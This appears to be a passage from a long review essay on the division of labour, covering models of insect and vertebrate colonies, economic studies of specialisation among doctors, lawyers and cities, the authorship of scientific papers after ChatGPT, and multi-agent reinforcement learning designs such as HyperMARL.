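More kinds of task allow more specialities but don't require them. Ito and Higginson describe a theory by Oster and Wilson in which a colony can have at most as many classes of worker as there are types of food. But most ant species have only one physical caste, even though their colonies have several kinds of work to do. In simulations by Netz and colleagues, extra tasks made members of larger groups switch between tasks more.

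### When the balance keeps changing

Ito and Higginson calculated which mix of workers serves a colony best when its need for two tasks, A and B, varies. A worker's abilities at the two tasks are

$$a_A = x^{\alpha}, \qquad a_B = (1-x)^{\alpha},$$

where $x$ is 1 for a complete A specialist, 0 for a complete B specialist, and something in between for everyone else. If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, a worker halfway between is at most half as good as a specialist at either task, and the best colony always consists of equal numbers of the two specialists. In their main results $\alpha$ is 0.5, which makes the halfway worker 71% as good as a specialist at both tasks. Each worker does one task at a time, the colony always assigns its workers in the best possible way, and its fitness falls with the average amount of unfinished work.

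Suppose there is one unit of work in total, and a colony of only A specialists could do one unit of A. A colony with equal numbers of each kind of specialist can then do up to half a unit of each task. A colony of generalists can do 0.71 units, split between the two tasks in any way.

| Need for A and B | Work that specialists leave unfinished | Work that generalists leave unfinished |
|---|---|---|
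| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Specialists do better until one task makes up more than 79% of the work. They therefore suit a colony whose needs stay close to an even balance, while generalists suit one whose needs swing from almost all one task to almost all the other. If there are only 0.7 units of work, generalists can finish any combination of tasks, but specialists still fall short when nearly all of the work is one task. Some colonies do best with a mix of specialists and generalists if conditions are fairly steady, or with moderate specialists if conditions are more changeable.

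Stable environments broadly favour division of labour, a view for which Taborsky and colleagues cite the model, but it also matters what varies. If a predator sometimes blocks the route to one kind of food, the colony still needs as much of that food but collects it less efficiently. With a moderate workload, half of the colony can still finish the easier task, so specialists are best even in very variable conditions, because they get more of the harder task done. If the harm from unfinished work varies instead, as when wet weather makes mould more dangerous, variable conditions usually favour generalists, and the workload matters less.

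Workers in the model keep the same abilities for life, as ants of different sizes do, so the model applies more directly to castes than to agents that learn. Ito and Higginson also found little data on how specialism relates to environmental variability, so the model's predictions remain largely untested.

### How long a task can wait

Staps and Tarnita (2022), in *When being flexible matters*, studied how quickly conditions change. In their main example, one task (say, foraging) yields four times as much in good conditions as in bad, and the other (say, nursing) yields the same in both. The colony has a stock of finished work for each task, which changes at the rate

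$$\frac{dS_i}{dt} = \gamma\,(a_iY_i - S_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of workers on task $i$, $Y_i$ is its current yield, and $\gamma$ measures how fast the stock runs down. Fitness is the average of $S_1 \times S_2$, so a colony with plenty of food and no nursing does badly.

Staps and Tarnita found that a colony should move workers between tasks only if conditions last long enough for it to respond, but not so long that the neglected task suffers. A colony that can respond very quickly should stop foraging in bad conditions if good conditions multiply the yield by more than

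$$1 + \frac{4\gamma}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which conditions change. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 1.8, so a fourfold difference is reason enough to stop. If conditions change a tenth as often, the threshold is 9, and the colony should keep some workers foraging even at a quarter of the yield.

Harvester ants can forage flexibly because they respond within minutes to day-to-day changes in humidity and store seeds for months. Other tasks can't be delayed the way foraging can. According to *Costs of task allocation with local feedback*, the brood of some species develops poorly after even a brief lapse in temperature control.

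In very changeable environments, Ito and Higginson mostly expect generalists, whereas Staps and Tarnita expect a rigid allocation. These predictions do not necessarily conflict, because Ito and Higginson varied how far conditions swing, while Staps and Tarnita varied how often they change. Ito and Higginson also let colonies reassign workers instantly. Versatile workers are of little use if reassigning them takes longer than the conditions last.

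A rigid allocation doesn't require specialists, because workers could swap tasks while the number on each task stayed the same. When Staps and Tarnita added a penalty for switching tasks, a large enough penalty kept workers at one task permanently, and it had to be larger where flexibility was more valuable. With smaller penalties and slowly changing conditions, workers did best to switch at random occasionally, even when nothing had changed. This helped the colony respond when conditions did change, although the switching might seem pointless to someone watching the colony in a steady laboratory.

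Staps and Tarnita also considered specialists that are more efficient than generalists. If a colony should perform a task in all conditions, any gain in efficiency is enough to favour specialists. If it should perform the task mainly in good conditions, the gain may have to be large. The cyanobacterium *Anabaena variabilis* fits this prediction. Some of its cells are dedicated to fixing nitrogen, which is possible day and night. Its other cells photosynthesise by day and also fix some nitrogen, for example at night.

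The model could also explain why Dornhaus's specialised ants were no faster than others. Some workers may keep to one task only because more efficient specialists have taken over the rest. But those efficient specialists should be faster, so the explanation works only if they were faster at a task that Dornhaus didn't film, or if their efficiency came from switching tasks less often.

### Workers that do nothing

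Up to half of the workers in an insect colony may be inactive, according to *Explaining workers' inactivity in social colonies from first principles*. Staps and Tarnita suggest that this could help the colony respond to change, if idle workers take up a new task sooner than busy ones. On that assumption, each worker in their model's best colonies was idle for up to 25% of the time. Workers of the ant *Leptothorax allardycei* are idle for 55% of the time, so the model would explain less than half of their idleness.

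Ito and Higginson took another approach, comparing colonies with solitary animals, which have to do both tasks alone. Social life brought the greatest advantage in steady environments where the colony usually finished its work, often leaving some members with nothing to do. From this they also infer that selection favours having spare workers. The inference is loose because fitness in the model depends only on unfinished work, so raising and feeding idle workers does not reduce it.

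Staps and Tarnita expect idleness where conditions change and the colony is slow to respond, whereas Ito and Higginson link it to steady conditions. Inactivity may not need to be useful, however. *Explaining workers' inactivity* proposes that it is a by-product of how workers learn and interact with their environment.

*Who needs 'lazy' workers?* reports that when researchers removed active ants, inactive ones replaced them, but when they removed inactive ants, no others took their place. Inactive ants therefore act as a reserve. This doesn't show that they evolved to be one, since an ant with a high response threshold would also stay inactive until work built up.

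### Harsh conditions and changeable ones

*Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* finds that harsh environments favour division of labour, which seems to contradict the idea that stable ones do. It simulates groups made up of a breeder and helpers, who may later become breeders. Helpers can defend the young, which risks the helpers' lives, or do work such as feeding the young, which makes the helpers less competitive when a breeding position becomes vacant. The breeder is most productive when the helpers do similar amounts of both.

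In this model, baseline mortality per breeding cycle is 30% in a harsh environment and 10% in a benign one. The rate stays constant throughout a simulation, so harshness is not the same as variability. For example, naked mole-rats live where rain is scarce and unpredictable, but the study classes their environment as benign because their burrows protect them.

Harshness matters in the model because members of larger groups survive better. When helpers also benefit from raising relatives, groups average about three members in the harsh environment and 16 in the benign one. An extra member benefits a small group more, so its helpers have more reason to make the breeder productive by covering both tasks. In harsh environments, low-ranking helpers do more of the defending and high-ranking helpers do more of the other work, while in benign environments the roles are reversed. Naked mole-rats and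 a cichlid that lives under heavy predation fit this pattern, but two species are limited evidence.

The effect of harshness also depends on how much group size improves survival. Where this benefit was small, division of labour emerged mainly in benign environments. eLife's editor and reviewers thought the evidence only partly supported the study's broader claim that the benefits of group size are the main driver, in part because the study explored a fairly narrow range of costs and benefits.

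The findings about harsh and stable environments therefore don't conflict, but the two conditions may be hard to separate in nature. High mortality makes a small workforce unsteady, which leads survivors to switch tasks in the model of Netz and colleagues. Deaths don't have this effect in the vertebrate model, because helpers choose by rank and don't respond to shortages. A field study comparing harsh and mild places would reflect both influences unless it recorded whether helpers changed task after a death.

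### Losing the specialists

Insect colonies can often compensate when specialists die. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance* describes how honeybee nurses start foraging early if a colony loses its foragers. In *Body Size and Behavioural Plasticity Interact to Influence the Performance*, bumblebee colonies without their largest and smallest workers partly made up for the loss, though perhaps only for a limited time. Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2009), in *Flexible task allocation and the organization of work in ants*, found that leaner ants did the extra work when a colony needed more foraging, as expected if hunger prompts ants to forage, as it does in the model of Kreider and colleagues.

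Human skills are harder to replace because people have to learn them from someone. If a disaster has an 80% chance of killing each person, a skill known by two people is lost 64% of the time, while one known by twenty is lost about 1% of the time.

Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated populations that invent tools and sometimes forget them. The population is either one guild or several guilds that share no knowledge. A tool is more likely to disappear if its guild has few members or many tools to remember. With 1,000 people, ten guilds maintain more tools than one, because each person has to remember only a fraction of them. The advantage disappears when conditions change:

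| Population of 1,000 | Tools with one guild | Tools with ten guilds |
|---|---|---|
| Steady conditions | 2,850 | 3,540 |
| Environment keeps switching between two states | 2,150 | 1,700 |
| After a fall to 200 people | 850 | 170 |

In the switching environment, 90% of new tools are useful in only one of the two states and are ten times as likely to disappear in the other. After the population falls, each of the ten guilds has only 20 members, so it can maintain only about 20 tools.

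Ben-Oren and colleagues also report a larger contrast, in which a population with ten guilds keeps 1% of its tools and one without guilds keeps 68%. But the first population falls from 2,500 people to 200 and the second only from 300 to 200, so much of the difference comes from the size of the shock. Assuming that guilds share no knowledge also increases the losses. Spreading the survivors evenly over the guilds may reduce them, since a real disaster could wipe out a whole guild.

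The model predicts less specialisation in changeable environments. Ben-Oren and colleagues checked this against records of 953 societies, counting how many of eight activities, such as metalworking and boat building, were done only by a skilled minority. Larger populations had more of these specialities, but the variability and predictability of plant growth had no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the estimates for predictability were imprecise and a variable harvest need not change how many pots or boats people want.

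### When demand shifts for trained agents

An artificial agent whose policy no longer changes can still switch tasks if it can observe what the team needs and has learned to respond. The evolved robots of Ferrante and colleagues switched roles when items piled up at the bottom of their slope. A strict specialist, which never acts outside its own task, couldn't do this without more training.

Agents that continue to learn can also adapt by learning new roles. In *Emergence of leadership in a robotic fish group*, a group of robotic fish faced 200 foraging tasks in a row, with a more difficult obstacle in tasks 61 to 120. The numbers of bold and cooperating fish quickly settled at levels that suited the new difficulty. The group succeeded in 84% of the tasks when the fish updated their strategies at a low rate and in 91.5% at a high rate, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference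 could be due to chance. Because the fish never stopped updating, the experiment doesn't show whether a group could handle a change using only the roles it had already learned.

Researchers could run a stricter test with the cooks of Mieczkowski and colleagues by training pairs on onion soup, stopping the training, and then switching the orders to a recipe that needs more work at one station. Generalists trained on a single recipe might do badly after the switch too, so poor results from specialists wouldn't be enough to show that specialisation was the cause. Researchers would also have to train both kinds of team on a changing mix of orders.

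## Do larger markets and cheaper coordination bring finer specialisation?

Smith expected people to specialise further as their market grew, and Becker and Murphy expected this to level off until coordination became cheaper. Economists have looked for these effects among doctors, lawyers and the workforces of whole cities, mostly by comparing small places with large ones.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because people choose where to live. If rare specialists move to big cities, the cities will look more specialised even if nobody changes occupation after arriving. Smith's claim could still be true, since the specialists may be moving to find enough customers. But the comparison would then be weak evidence that people who start out alike become different when their market grows.

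### Doctors and lawyers

*Physicians' Services and the Division of Labor across Local Markets* (Baumgardner, 1988) found that American general practitioners performed a narrower range of procedures if they worked in a more populated county or in one with more elderly people. Elderly people need more medical care, so the second finding suggests that demand matters, and not just some other feature of populous places. Doctors who worked fewer hours also performed fewer kinds of procedure. This fits Rosen's argument about the fixed cost of learning, because a doctor with less time to use each skill has less reason to acquire many of them. The results don't show whether populous counties made doctors narrow their practice or attracted those who already preferred a narrow one.

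Having more producers doesn't always favour specialisation, even in theory. In Baumgardner's (1988) model in *The Division of Labor, Local Markets, and Worker Organization*, specialisation rises with the number of local producers if they cooperate, but may fall if they don't. A plausible reason is that doctors, for example, earn less from a procedure when rivals also offer it, so each takes up other procedures as well. If they cooperate, they can instead agree on who does what.

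Garicano and Hubbard (2009), in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, used confidential records from a 1992 census of American services. Law offices reported how many of their lawyers worked mainly in each of 13 fields, such as tax or criminal law, and classed the rest as general practitioners. Nationally, 71% of lawyers specialised.

Clients in a big city may have different legal problems from those in a small town, which could attract specialists whatever the size of the market. Garicano and Hubbard therefore concentrated on about 6,000 offices in small, fairly isolated counties. Lubbock, Texas, has about twice as many jobs as Abilene, and its clients may have twice as many of the same problems. Garicano and Hubbard also controlled for the mix of local industries and the size of local employers. After these controls, the share of revenue from individuals hardly varied with county size,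 which suggests that the kind of demand was similar across counties.

Doubling the number of jobs in a county was associated with a rise of 9.5 percentage points in the share of lawyers who specialised. The share was about 27 points higher in a county with 90,000 jobs than in one with 12,000. These are large effects, and the careful choice of counties makes this strong field evidence for Smith's claim. However, the controls account for differences between clients but not for where lawyers choose to work, and a graduate who wants to do only criminal law might avoid a small county.

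The levelling off that Becker and Murphy predicted doesn't show up clearly in these data. Across the whole country, doubling the number of jobs went with a rise of about 6 points, and the estimates were very similar when Garicano and Hubbard used only markets with more than 200,000 jobs. Among the biggest cities, though, clients' needs change with size, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between small counties. The 13 fields are also broad. A criminal lawyer who began to handle only fraud would still count as a criminal lawyer, so specialisation could continue or stop without any change in the census figures.

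Specialists in different fields can coordinate inside one firm or by referring clients between firms. In the small counties, about half of the additional specialisation took the form of lawyers working in firms devoted to a single field. The share was only 14% in business fields such as corporate and tax law, where lawyers mostly draft agreements. It was 41% in business fields that deal with disputes, such as insurance, and 66% in fields that serve individuals.

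Referrals may explain the difference. A lawyer who sends a client elsewhere loses the fee, so may keep a case that a specialist would handle better. Lawyers who share a firm's revenue have less reason to do this. Garicano and Hubbard find considerable support for this explanation, though they would need direct records of referrals to confirm it. If it is right, part of the difficulty of coordinating specialists comes from conflicts of interest, which better communication wouldn't remove.

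### Rare occupations in large cities

Because studies of one profession may not apply to the rest of the economy, Duranton and Jayet (2011), in *Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?*, compared occupations across 360 French urban areas, using records of 4.2 million workers from the 1990 census. Like Smith, they assumed that a specialist needs enough work to fill the day, so they expected to find rare occupations more often in large cities.

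The researchers divided the occupations in each sector into four groups, from the most common to the rarest, and asked whether the rarest made up a larger share of jobs in larger cities. Counting how many occupations a city has would have been a weaker test, because a larger population will contain more of them by chance. They also allowed for differences in the sectors that each city has. Converting their estimates into ratios gives the following pattern:

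| Population of the urban area | Frequency of the rarest occupations, relative to the most common (smallest areas = 1) |
|---|---|
| Under 20,000 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 to 39,999 | 1.01 |
| 40,000 to 79,999 | 1.06 |
| 80,000 to 149,999 | 1.12 |
| 150,000 to 299,999 | 1.24 |
| 300,000 to 1,999,999 | 1.37 |
| Paris | 1.69 |

The rarest occupations were thus about 70% more frequent in Paris than in the smallest urban areas. The figure was almost the same when Duranton and Jayet drew the boundaries between the groups differently. Specialisation again shows no sign of levelling off, although Paris is also unusual in ways other than its size.

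Rarity is an imperfect sign of specialisation. Managers, for example, may gather in large cities for reasons unrelated to the division of labour. Duranton and Jayet checked for such problems with alternative definitions and report that the result held. The official list of occupations also puts all university professors in one category, whatever their subject, so it probably misses some of the specialisation in large cities. Baumgardner's data on procedures could be used to detect differences within an occupation, but covered only doctors.

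The French study compares places at one moment and doesn't follow workers who move, so the figures in the table can't show whether a rare specialist in Paris trained there because the city offered enough work or arrived already trained.

Tian (2021), in *Division of Labor and Productivity Advantage of Cities*, found that Brazilian firms in larger cities divided their work more finely, even after she controlled for firm size. Zheng (2019), in *Discussion of "Division of Labor and Productivity Advantage of Cities"*, describes the data as records matching manufacturing workers to their employers from 2006 to 2014, and notes that firms in sectors with more complex products also divided their work more.

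The Brazilian project models sorting directly, though of firms rather than workers. In its model, firms that gain most from dividing their work can choose large cities, and a large city can also increase the division of labour in any firm. The estimates attribute 16% of the productivity advantage of larger cities to the division of labour. Half of that comes from where firms choose to locate and half from the effect of the city, so city size does seem to have its own effect, but it accounts for only about 8% of the productivity advantage. These figures depend on the model describing firms' choices well.

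In this model, a city increases the division of labour by making it less costly. Larger cities therefore have both a larger market and lower coordination costs, as Becker and Murphy had noted, so a correlation between city size and specialisation can't show which matters more. Either could also explain the French figures.

### When handing over work becomes easier

A better test of Becker and Murphy would vary the cost of coordination while holding market size constant. American hospitals come close to providing one. Family doctors traditionally treated their patients in their own offices and in hospital, but many hospitals now employ hospitalists, doctors who treat only inpatients. Meltzer and Chung, in *Coordination, Switching Costs, and the Division of Labor in General Medicine*, explain this change as a trade-off between the cost of coordinating two doctors and the cost to one doctor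 of switching between two places. They report strong empirical support for their model.

The number of patients a family doctor has in hospital can determine whether handing them over to a hospitalist saves time. Suppose a trip to the hospital and back takes the family doctor 40 minutes, and each handover takes 20 minutes of the two doctors' combined time. A doctor with four patients in hospital spends 10 minutes of travel on each, so keeping them takes less time. With only one patient there, the trip takes 40 minutes and a handover saves time. The number of doctors and patients in the city could be the same in both cases. If the handover time were halved, the two arrangements would take equal time for the doctor with four patients.

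Language models could make handovers easier in research. For example, an analyst can ask one to document code for the colleague who will write the paper. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) tested whether scientists' work became more specialised after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Bianchini and Coroama expected fewer people to contribute to each task, because a language model can supply some of what a colleague would have added. They also expected each researcher to do fewer tasks and to overlap less with co-authors. They expected these changes to be stronger in new teams, which have no established routines to revise.

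The data come from 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. The journal requires authors to state who contributed to each of 14 activities, which Bianchini and Coroama grouped into six: ideas, data and coding, carrying out the study, writing, coordination, and funding. They compared each year with 2022, controlling for field and for the team's size, experience and international spread.

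Before 2022, authors were taking on slightly more tasks over time and their tasks were overlapping more, but both trends then reversed. By 2025, the average author did 0.08 fewer tasks than in 2022, out of a little over three. The overlap between two authors' tasks fell by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the earlier average was 0.52. The share of the team that contributed to writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the share that contributed ideas fell by 2.6. New teams accounted for most of the change, while established teams did not depart significantly from their earlier trends on any of these measures.

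These changes are small. In a team of ten, a drop of 0.08 tasks per author amounts to about one person dropping one task. The raw average was almost the same in 2024–2025 (3.21 tasks per author) as before the pandemic in 2018–2019 (3.22). Teams had become slightly smaller, which affects the comparison, but the main evidence is still that an earlier rise in tasks per author stopped and reversed. How much specialisation increased because of the change therefore depends on whether that rise would otherwise have continued.

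The results are also less independent than they seem. If 78% of a team write, 67% contribute ideas, and so on, the six shares add up to the average number of tasks per author, so a fall in participation and a fall in tasks per author are the same change counted in two ways. That change also partly explains the fall in overlap. If authors took on the six tasks at random, a fall of 0.08 tasks per author would reduce their overlap by about 0.012, two thirds of the observed change. Real authors don't choose at random, so this estimate is rough, but it leaves little evidence that teams began to divide their work in a new way.

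Bianchini and Coroama acknowledge that they have no comparison group, since every team could use ChatGPT after 2022, and no record of which teams did. Comparing new teams with established ones partly makes up for this. But a team counts as established only if exactly the same set of authors had published together before, so a team of six past co-authors and one newcomer counts as new. Established teams also supplied only 14,983 of the papers, which makes a small change among them harder to detect. The number of tasks per author departed significantly from its earlier trend in only three of 21 fields (medicine, economics and the social sciences).

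If the change does come from language models, easier handovers may not be the reason. A researcher who can get statistical help from a program needs fewer colleagues for the analysis, whether or not handing over work has become easier. The contribution statements can't separate these effects. Each statement also covers only one paper. Someone who only writes on one paper and only analyses data on the next would look like a specialist on both, despite doing both jobs.

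### Is efficiency the reason?

Most of these studies measure how specialised people are, not how much more they produce as a result. According to Taborsky and colleagues, Diehl and Preisendörfer doubt that efficiency gains are the main reason for increasing specialisation in modern societies. Specialised work has disadvantages for both groups and individuals, and norms and power can also influence how work is divided. In a couple, one partner may do all the laundry because custom expects it, or because the other refuses, even if sharing it would save time.

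This objection is strongest where people can't easily leave or sell their work to someone else. It explains less about the lawyers, because a norm that lawyers should specialise would have to be stronger in a county with twice as many jobs, and it isn't obvious why it would be. Still, a correlation between market size and specialisation doesn't show that every further division of work brings a net benefit.

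### People and programs that discover trade

The doctors and lawyers in these studies already know that they can sell one service and buy everything else. In a laboratory experiment, Crockett, Smith and Wilson (2009, *Exchange and Specialisation as a Discovery Process*) gave participants two goods to produce and paid them for consuming both. Participants could send goods to one another, but had to discover for themselves that exchange was possible and worthwhile. Many did, and then shifted production towards the good they were better at making. Others remained close to self-sufficient, although they could have earned more by trading.

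The experiment shows that people don't automatically specialise when they would benefit from it. As in the two-good model of exchange, a participant gains only by producing more of one good than they need and trusting someone else to do the same with the other. But the researchers had given the participants different productive abilities, so the participants discovered how to use an advantage that already existed, as in Ricardo's theory. The experiment therefore doesn't show that identical people would have become different.

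In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a simulated world where they could gather, exchange and eat fruit. The agents learned to barter, and their prices responded to scarcity much as economic theory predicts. Here too, the designers had built in different tastes and abilities, so an agent's choice of which fruit to produce is only weak evidence of emergent specialisation.

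Some agents in that world became merchants, a role nobody had designed. Where fruit was unevenly spread, prices came to differ between regions, and these agents learned to buy it where it was cheap and carry it to where it was expensive. They could do this only because other agents had already learned to trade, which recalls Young's argument that the division of labour creates the conditions for more of it.

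In the AI Economist, a simulation Stephan Zheng and colleagues used to design taxes, agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Agents with high building skill become builders, and those with low skill gather materials and sell them. All the agents share one neural network, but they can behave differently because the network receives each agent's skill as an input. The skills are fixed in advance, however, so only the choice of occupation emerges from learning. A stronger test would start all the agents with the same skill and let each agent's skill grow with use.

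### Competition without trade

Competition might drive agents into different work even if they have nothing to exchange. Li (2026) explores this in a January preprint, *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, using programs that predict things like cryptocurrency prices, traffic and the weather. Conditions switch between four or six regimes, such as clear, cloudy and stormy weather. At each step, every learner picks a prediction method, and only the learner with the best result learns from it. The winner becomes more likely to use the same method when that regime recurs, and its "affinity" for the regime rises.

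Li calculates specialisation from these affinities. If $\alpha_r$ is a learner's affinity for regime $r$, with all its affinities adding up to 1, the index for $R$ regimes is

$$SI = 1 - \frac{-\sum_r \alpha_r\log\alpha_r}{\log R}.$$

The index is 0 for a learner with no preference and 1 for a learner with an affinity for only one regime. With four regimes, an affinity of 0.7 for one and 0.1 for each of the others gives 0.32. The index averaged 0.75 across six datasets when learners received a bonus for working in their preferred regime. Without the bonus, it still exceeded 0.30 in every dataset, compared with about 0.13 for a random baseline. Li concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists.

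The index doesn't measure division of labour in the sense of agents doing different tasks. Without the bonus, affinities don't affect what a learner does. They only record where it has won, and every learner still makes predictions in every regime. The index is also calculated separately for each learner, so it would be 1 if all of them had the same favourite regime. That would not count as division of labour under normalised mutual entropy.

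The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of learning by doing. Only winners learn, so a learner that wins in stormy weather gets better at predicting storms and is more likely to win there again, while the others gain nothing from their attempts. This resembles the feedback between work and thresholds that Theraulaz and colleagues describe in ants.

Li also claims to prove that when there are more learners than regimes, two learners with identical affinities can't be in equilibrium, because at least one could gain by changing. The proof miscounts the rivals in the regime that a learner moves to, subtracting one where it should add one. Suppose four learners compete in two equally valuable regimes, with two in each. Each learner earns half of a regime's value. A learner that moved would share the other regime with two rivals and earn only a third, so none gains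 by moving, even though each shares its regime with a learner that has identical affinities. A weaker claim does hold. If all four learners are in one regime, any of them would earn more by moving to the empty one.

The preprint reports 4.3 times as much specialisation as three standard methods of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Those methods train agents to earn reward, so a low specialisation score is not a failure if generalists earn as much. Li's comparison of prediction quality is more relevant, and in it diverse populations outperformed uniform ones by 26.5%. To find out what competition contributes, an experimenter would have to let every learner learn from its own results while still rewarding only the best, and then measure what each learner does.

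## Do roles need separate networks?

Identical agents that share one network can in principle take on any set of roles if they have IDs, but they may not learn those roles in training. Researchers have therefore compared teams whose agents share all, some or none of their weights.

Li and colleagues tested eleven scenarios, from simulated hunts to StarCraft battles, and found that one shared network with agent IDs generally did better than separate networks. They attribute this to the shared network having more experience to learn from. The exception was a simulated robot ant whose body parts acted as separate agents.

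### Designs between one network and many

SePS, Christianos and colleagues' method for grouping agents, begins with pre-training. A network learns to summarise the outcomes of each agent's actions, a clustering algorithm groups the agents by these summaries, and each cluster then gets its own policy network. SePS can't help identical agents become different, because they all end up in the same cluster.

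CDS, which Chenghao Li, Tonghan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines a shared network with a private part for each agent. It also gives agents extra reward for behaviour that reveals which agent is acting. This reward raises the mutual information between an agent's identity and its behaviour, which is closely related to the index biologists use to measure division of labour. If agents trained with CDS scored high on that index, it would therefore be weak evidence that the task itself had favoured specialists. According to Tessera and colleagues, Fu and colleagues found that CDS did worse than both full sharing and separate networks.

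Kaleidoscope, the method of Li and colleagues, shares one set of weights among all agents and gives each agent a threshold for every weight. If a weight's absolute value is below an agent's threshold, that agent's policy treats the weight as zero. For example, if the shared weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, an agent with thresholds of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 uses 0.8, −0.5 and 0, while one with thresholds of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 uses 0, −0.5 and 0.3. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the weights. A threshold can set a weight to zero but can't reverse its sign, so agents that should respond in opposite ways to the same observation have to rely on different weights.

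In the hunt where predators with a fully shared network all chased the same prey, four predators trained with Kaleidoscope split into two teams and surrounded both prey. But Kaleidoscope includes a bonus for agents switching off different weights from one another, and removing this bonus hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. The hunt therefore shows that agents can divide the work when training pushes them to differ, which is a weaker result than showing that they divide it simply because they are free to differ.

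The designs differ in what the agents have in common:

| Design | What the agents share | Where they can differ |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Every weight | In what they observe, and by chance |
| One network with agent IDs | Every weight | Also in their response to the label |
| SePS | Every weight within a cluster | Between clusters |
| CDS | A common network | In a private part for each agent |
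| Kaleidoscope | The values of the weights | In which weights are switched off |
| HyperMARL | A network that generates weights | In the weights it generates for them |
| Separate networks | Nothing | In every weight |

Tonghan Wang and colleagues had already tried to learn roles directly in 2020, with two methods called ROMA and RODE. In both, an agent's role depends on its own history, and its policy depends on the role. This should suit agents that start out alike, since chance gives them different histories and they need no labels. Tessera and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments because a comparison, also from 2020, had found little practical advantage in them. A comparison that early is weak evidence against the whole approach.

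DiCo (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024) lets a designer set in advance how different the agents' policies should be, though the agents still work out who does what. Because the designer chose the amount of diversity, a diverse team trained this way is not evidence that the task rewards diversity. Tessera and colleagues used the published setting for two agents but had trouble finding a good setting for four or eight. DiCo may be more useful as an experimental tool, since a researcher could raise the diversity step by step and see whether the team gets more reward.

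### How HyperMARL generates a policy for each agent

In an ordinary shared network with IDs, the label and the observation enter side by side and pass through the same weights. Tessera and colleagues separate them. In the main version of HyperMARL, a training round works like this:

1. Each agent has an embedding, a short list of numbers that stands for that agent. The embeddings start out at right angles to one another, and training can change them.
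2. The hypernetwork takes an agent's embedding and outputs a full set of weights for that agent's policy.
3. The policy uses those weights to turn the agent's observation into a probability for each action.
4. After a batch of experience, the training algorithm works out how each agent's generated weights should change to earn more reward.
5. It converts these changes into a single update of the hypernetwork, which all the agents share.

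In symbols, if $\psi$ stands for the hypernetwork's weights, the update follows

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_i \mathbf{J}_i\, Z_i.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the change to agent $i$'s policy implied by its experience, and $\mathbf{J}_i$ describes how that policy responds to changes in the hypernetwork. $\mathbf{J}_i$ depends on the agent's identity, not on its latest observations.

In the simplest hypernetwork, each agent's weights are the sum of a common set and a set of its own. This can help in cases like the earlier example of two agents that should learn opposite actions. There, a shared network with nine observation inputs gave updates with a cosine similarity of −0.9, because the agents had nine weights in common and only one each to themselves. The hypernetwork would give each agent nine weights of its own as well as the nine common ones, which would raise the similarity to −0.5. Changes to the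 common weights would still cancel, but each agent's own weights would change as fast as they would in a separate network.

Tessera and colleagues instead emphasise that HyperMARL averages the noise in each agent's experience before combining the agents. This can't by itself explain why the method works, because $\mathbf{J}_i$ is fixed during an update, so multiplying every sample by it and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first. More plausibly, the method works because it gives each agent more freedom in how it responds to observations.

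For a small team, HyperMARL uses more weights than either a shared network or separate networks. But its weight count hardly grows as agents are added, while the total for separate networks grows in proportion to the number of agents.

### Results with two to thirty agents

Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL in 22 scenarios. The most relevant is Dispersion, in which four identical agents do best by each collecting a different piece of food. A single network shared by all agents and given their IDs learned this poorly, even when it trained for twice as long or had as many weights as HyperMARL. HyperMARL matched separate networks in reward and how much the agents' policies differed.

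In the other scenarios that call for different behaviour, the environment already distinguishes the agents. In Navigation, each agent earns reward for getting closer to its goal. Full sharing with IDs did about as well as the alternatives for two or four agents, even when every agent had a different goal, but HyperMARL did better with eight. Tessera and colleagues think the difference from Dispersion comes from Navigation's frequent rewards, since agents in Dispersion get no reward until they reach food.

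In Blind-Particle Spread, 15 or 30 agents each have a colour and must go to the landmark of that colour. They can't see their own colour, so they have to learn from their rewards where to go. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Team | One network with IDs | SePS | HyperMARL | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 colours | −228 | −202 | −191 | −217 |
| 30 agents, 3 colours | −430 | −407 | −398 | −415 |
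| 30 agents, 5 equal groups | −835 | −422 | −418 | −403 |
| 30 agents, 5 unequal groups | −781 | −412 | −390 | −411 |

With three colours, the shared network came close to the others, and its margin of error overlapped with HyperMARL's. With five colours, its losses were about twice as large. The number of roles seems to have mattered more than the number of agents. HyperMARL's small lead over SePS means little, because Tessera and colleagues tuned HyperMARL for each scenario but ran SePS with its original settings.

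HyperMARL also matched methods with separate policies on a simulated humanoid controlled by 17 agents, where ordinary parameter sharing did worse. But the agents control different joints, such as a knee or a shoulder, so their roles differ from the start and the result is weak evidence about agents that begin alike.

A plain shared network did as well as HyperMARL in SMAX, a set of simulated battles with 2 to 20 agents where similar behaviour works well. It may have learned slightly faster on some of the simpler maps. On a 20-agent map, the shared network won 42% of its battles at its best learning rate. At the same learning rate, HyperMARL won between 9% and 45%, depending on the size of the embeddings and the hypernetwork. HyperMARL's extra flexibility did not help there, and it gave the designers more settings to tune.

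### Apple-eaters and cleaners

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, asked a similar question about small language models. They kept the models fixed and trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Each agent either had its own adapter or shared one with the whole team. At each decision, the agent chose from a menu of currently possible actions, such as cleaning a patch of dirt, and an ordinary program worked out the individual steps.

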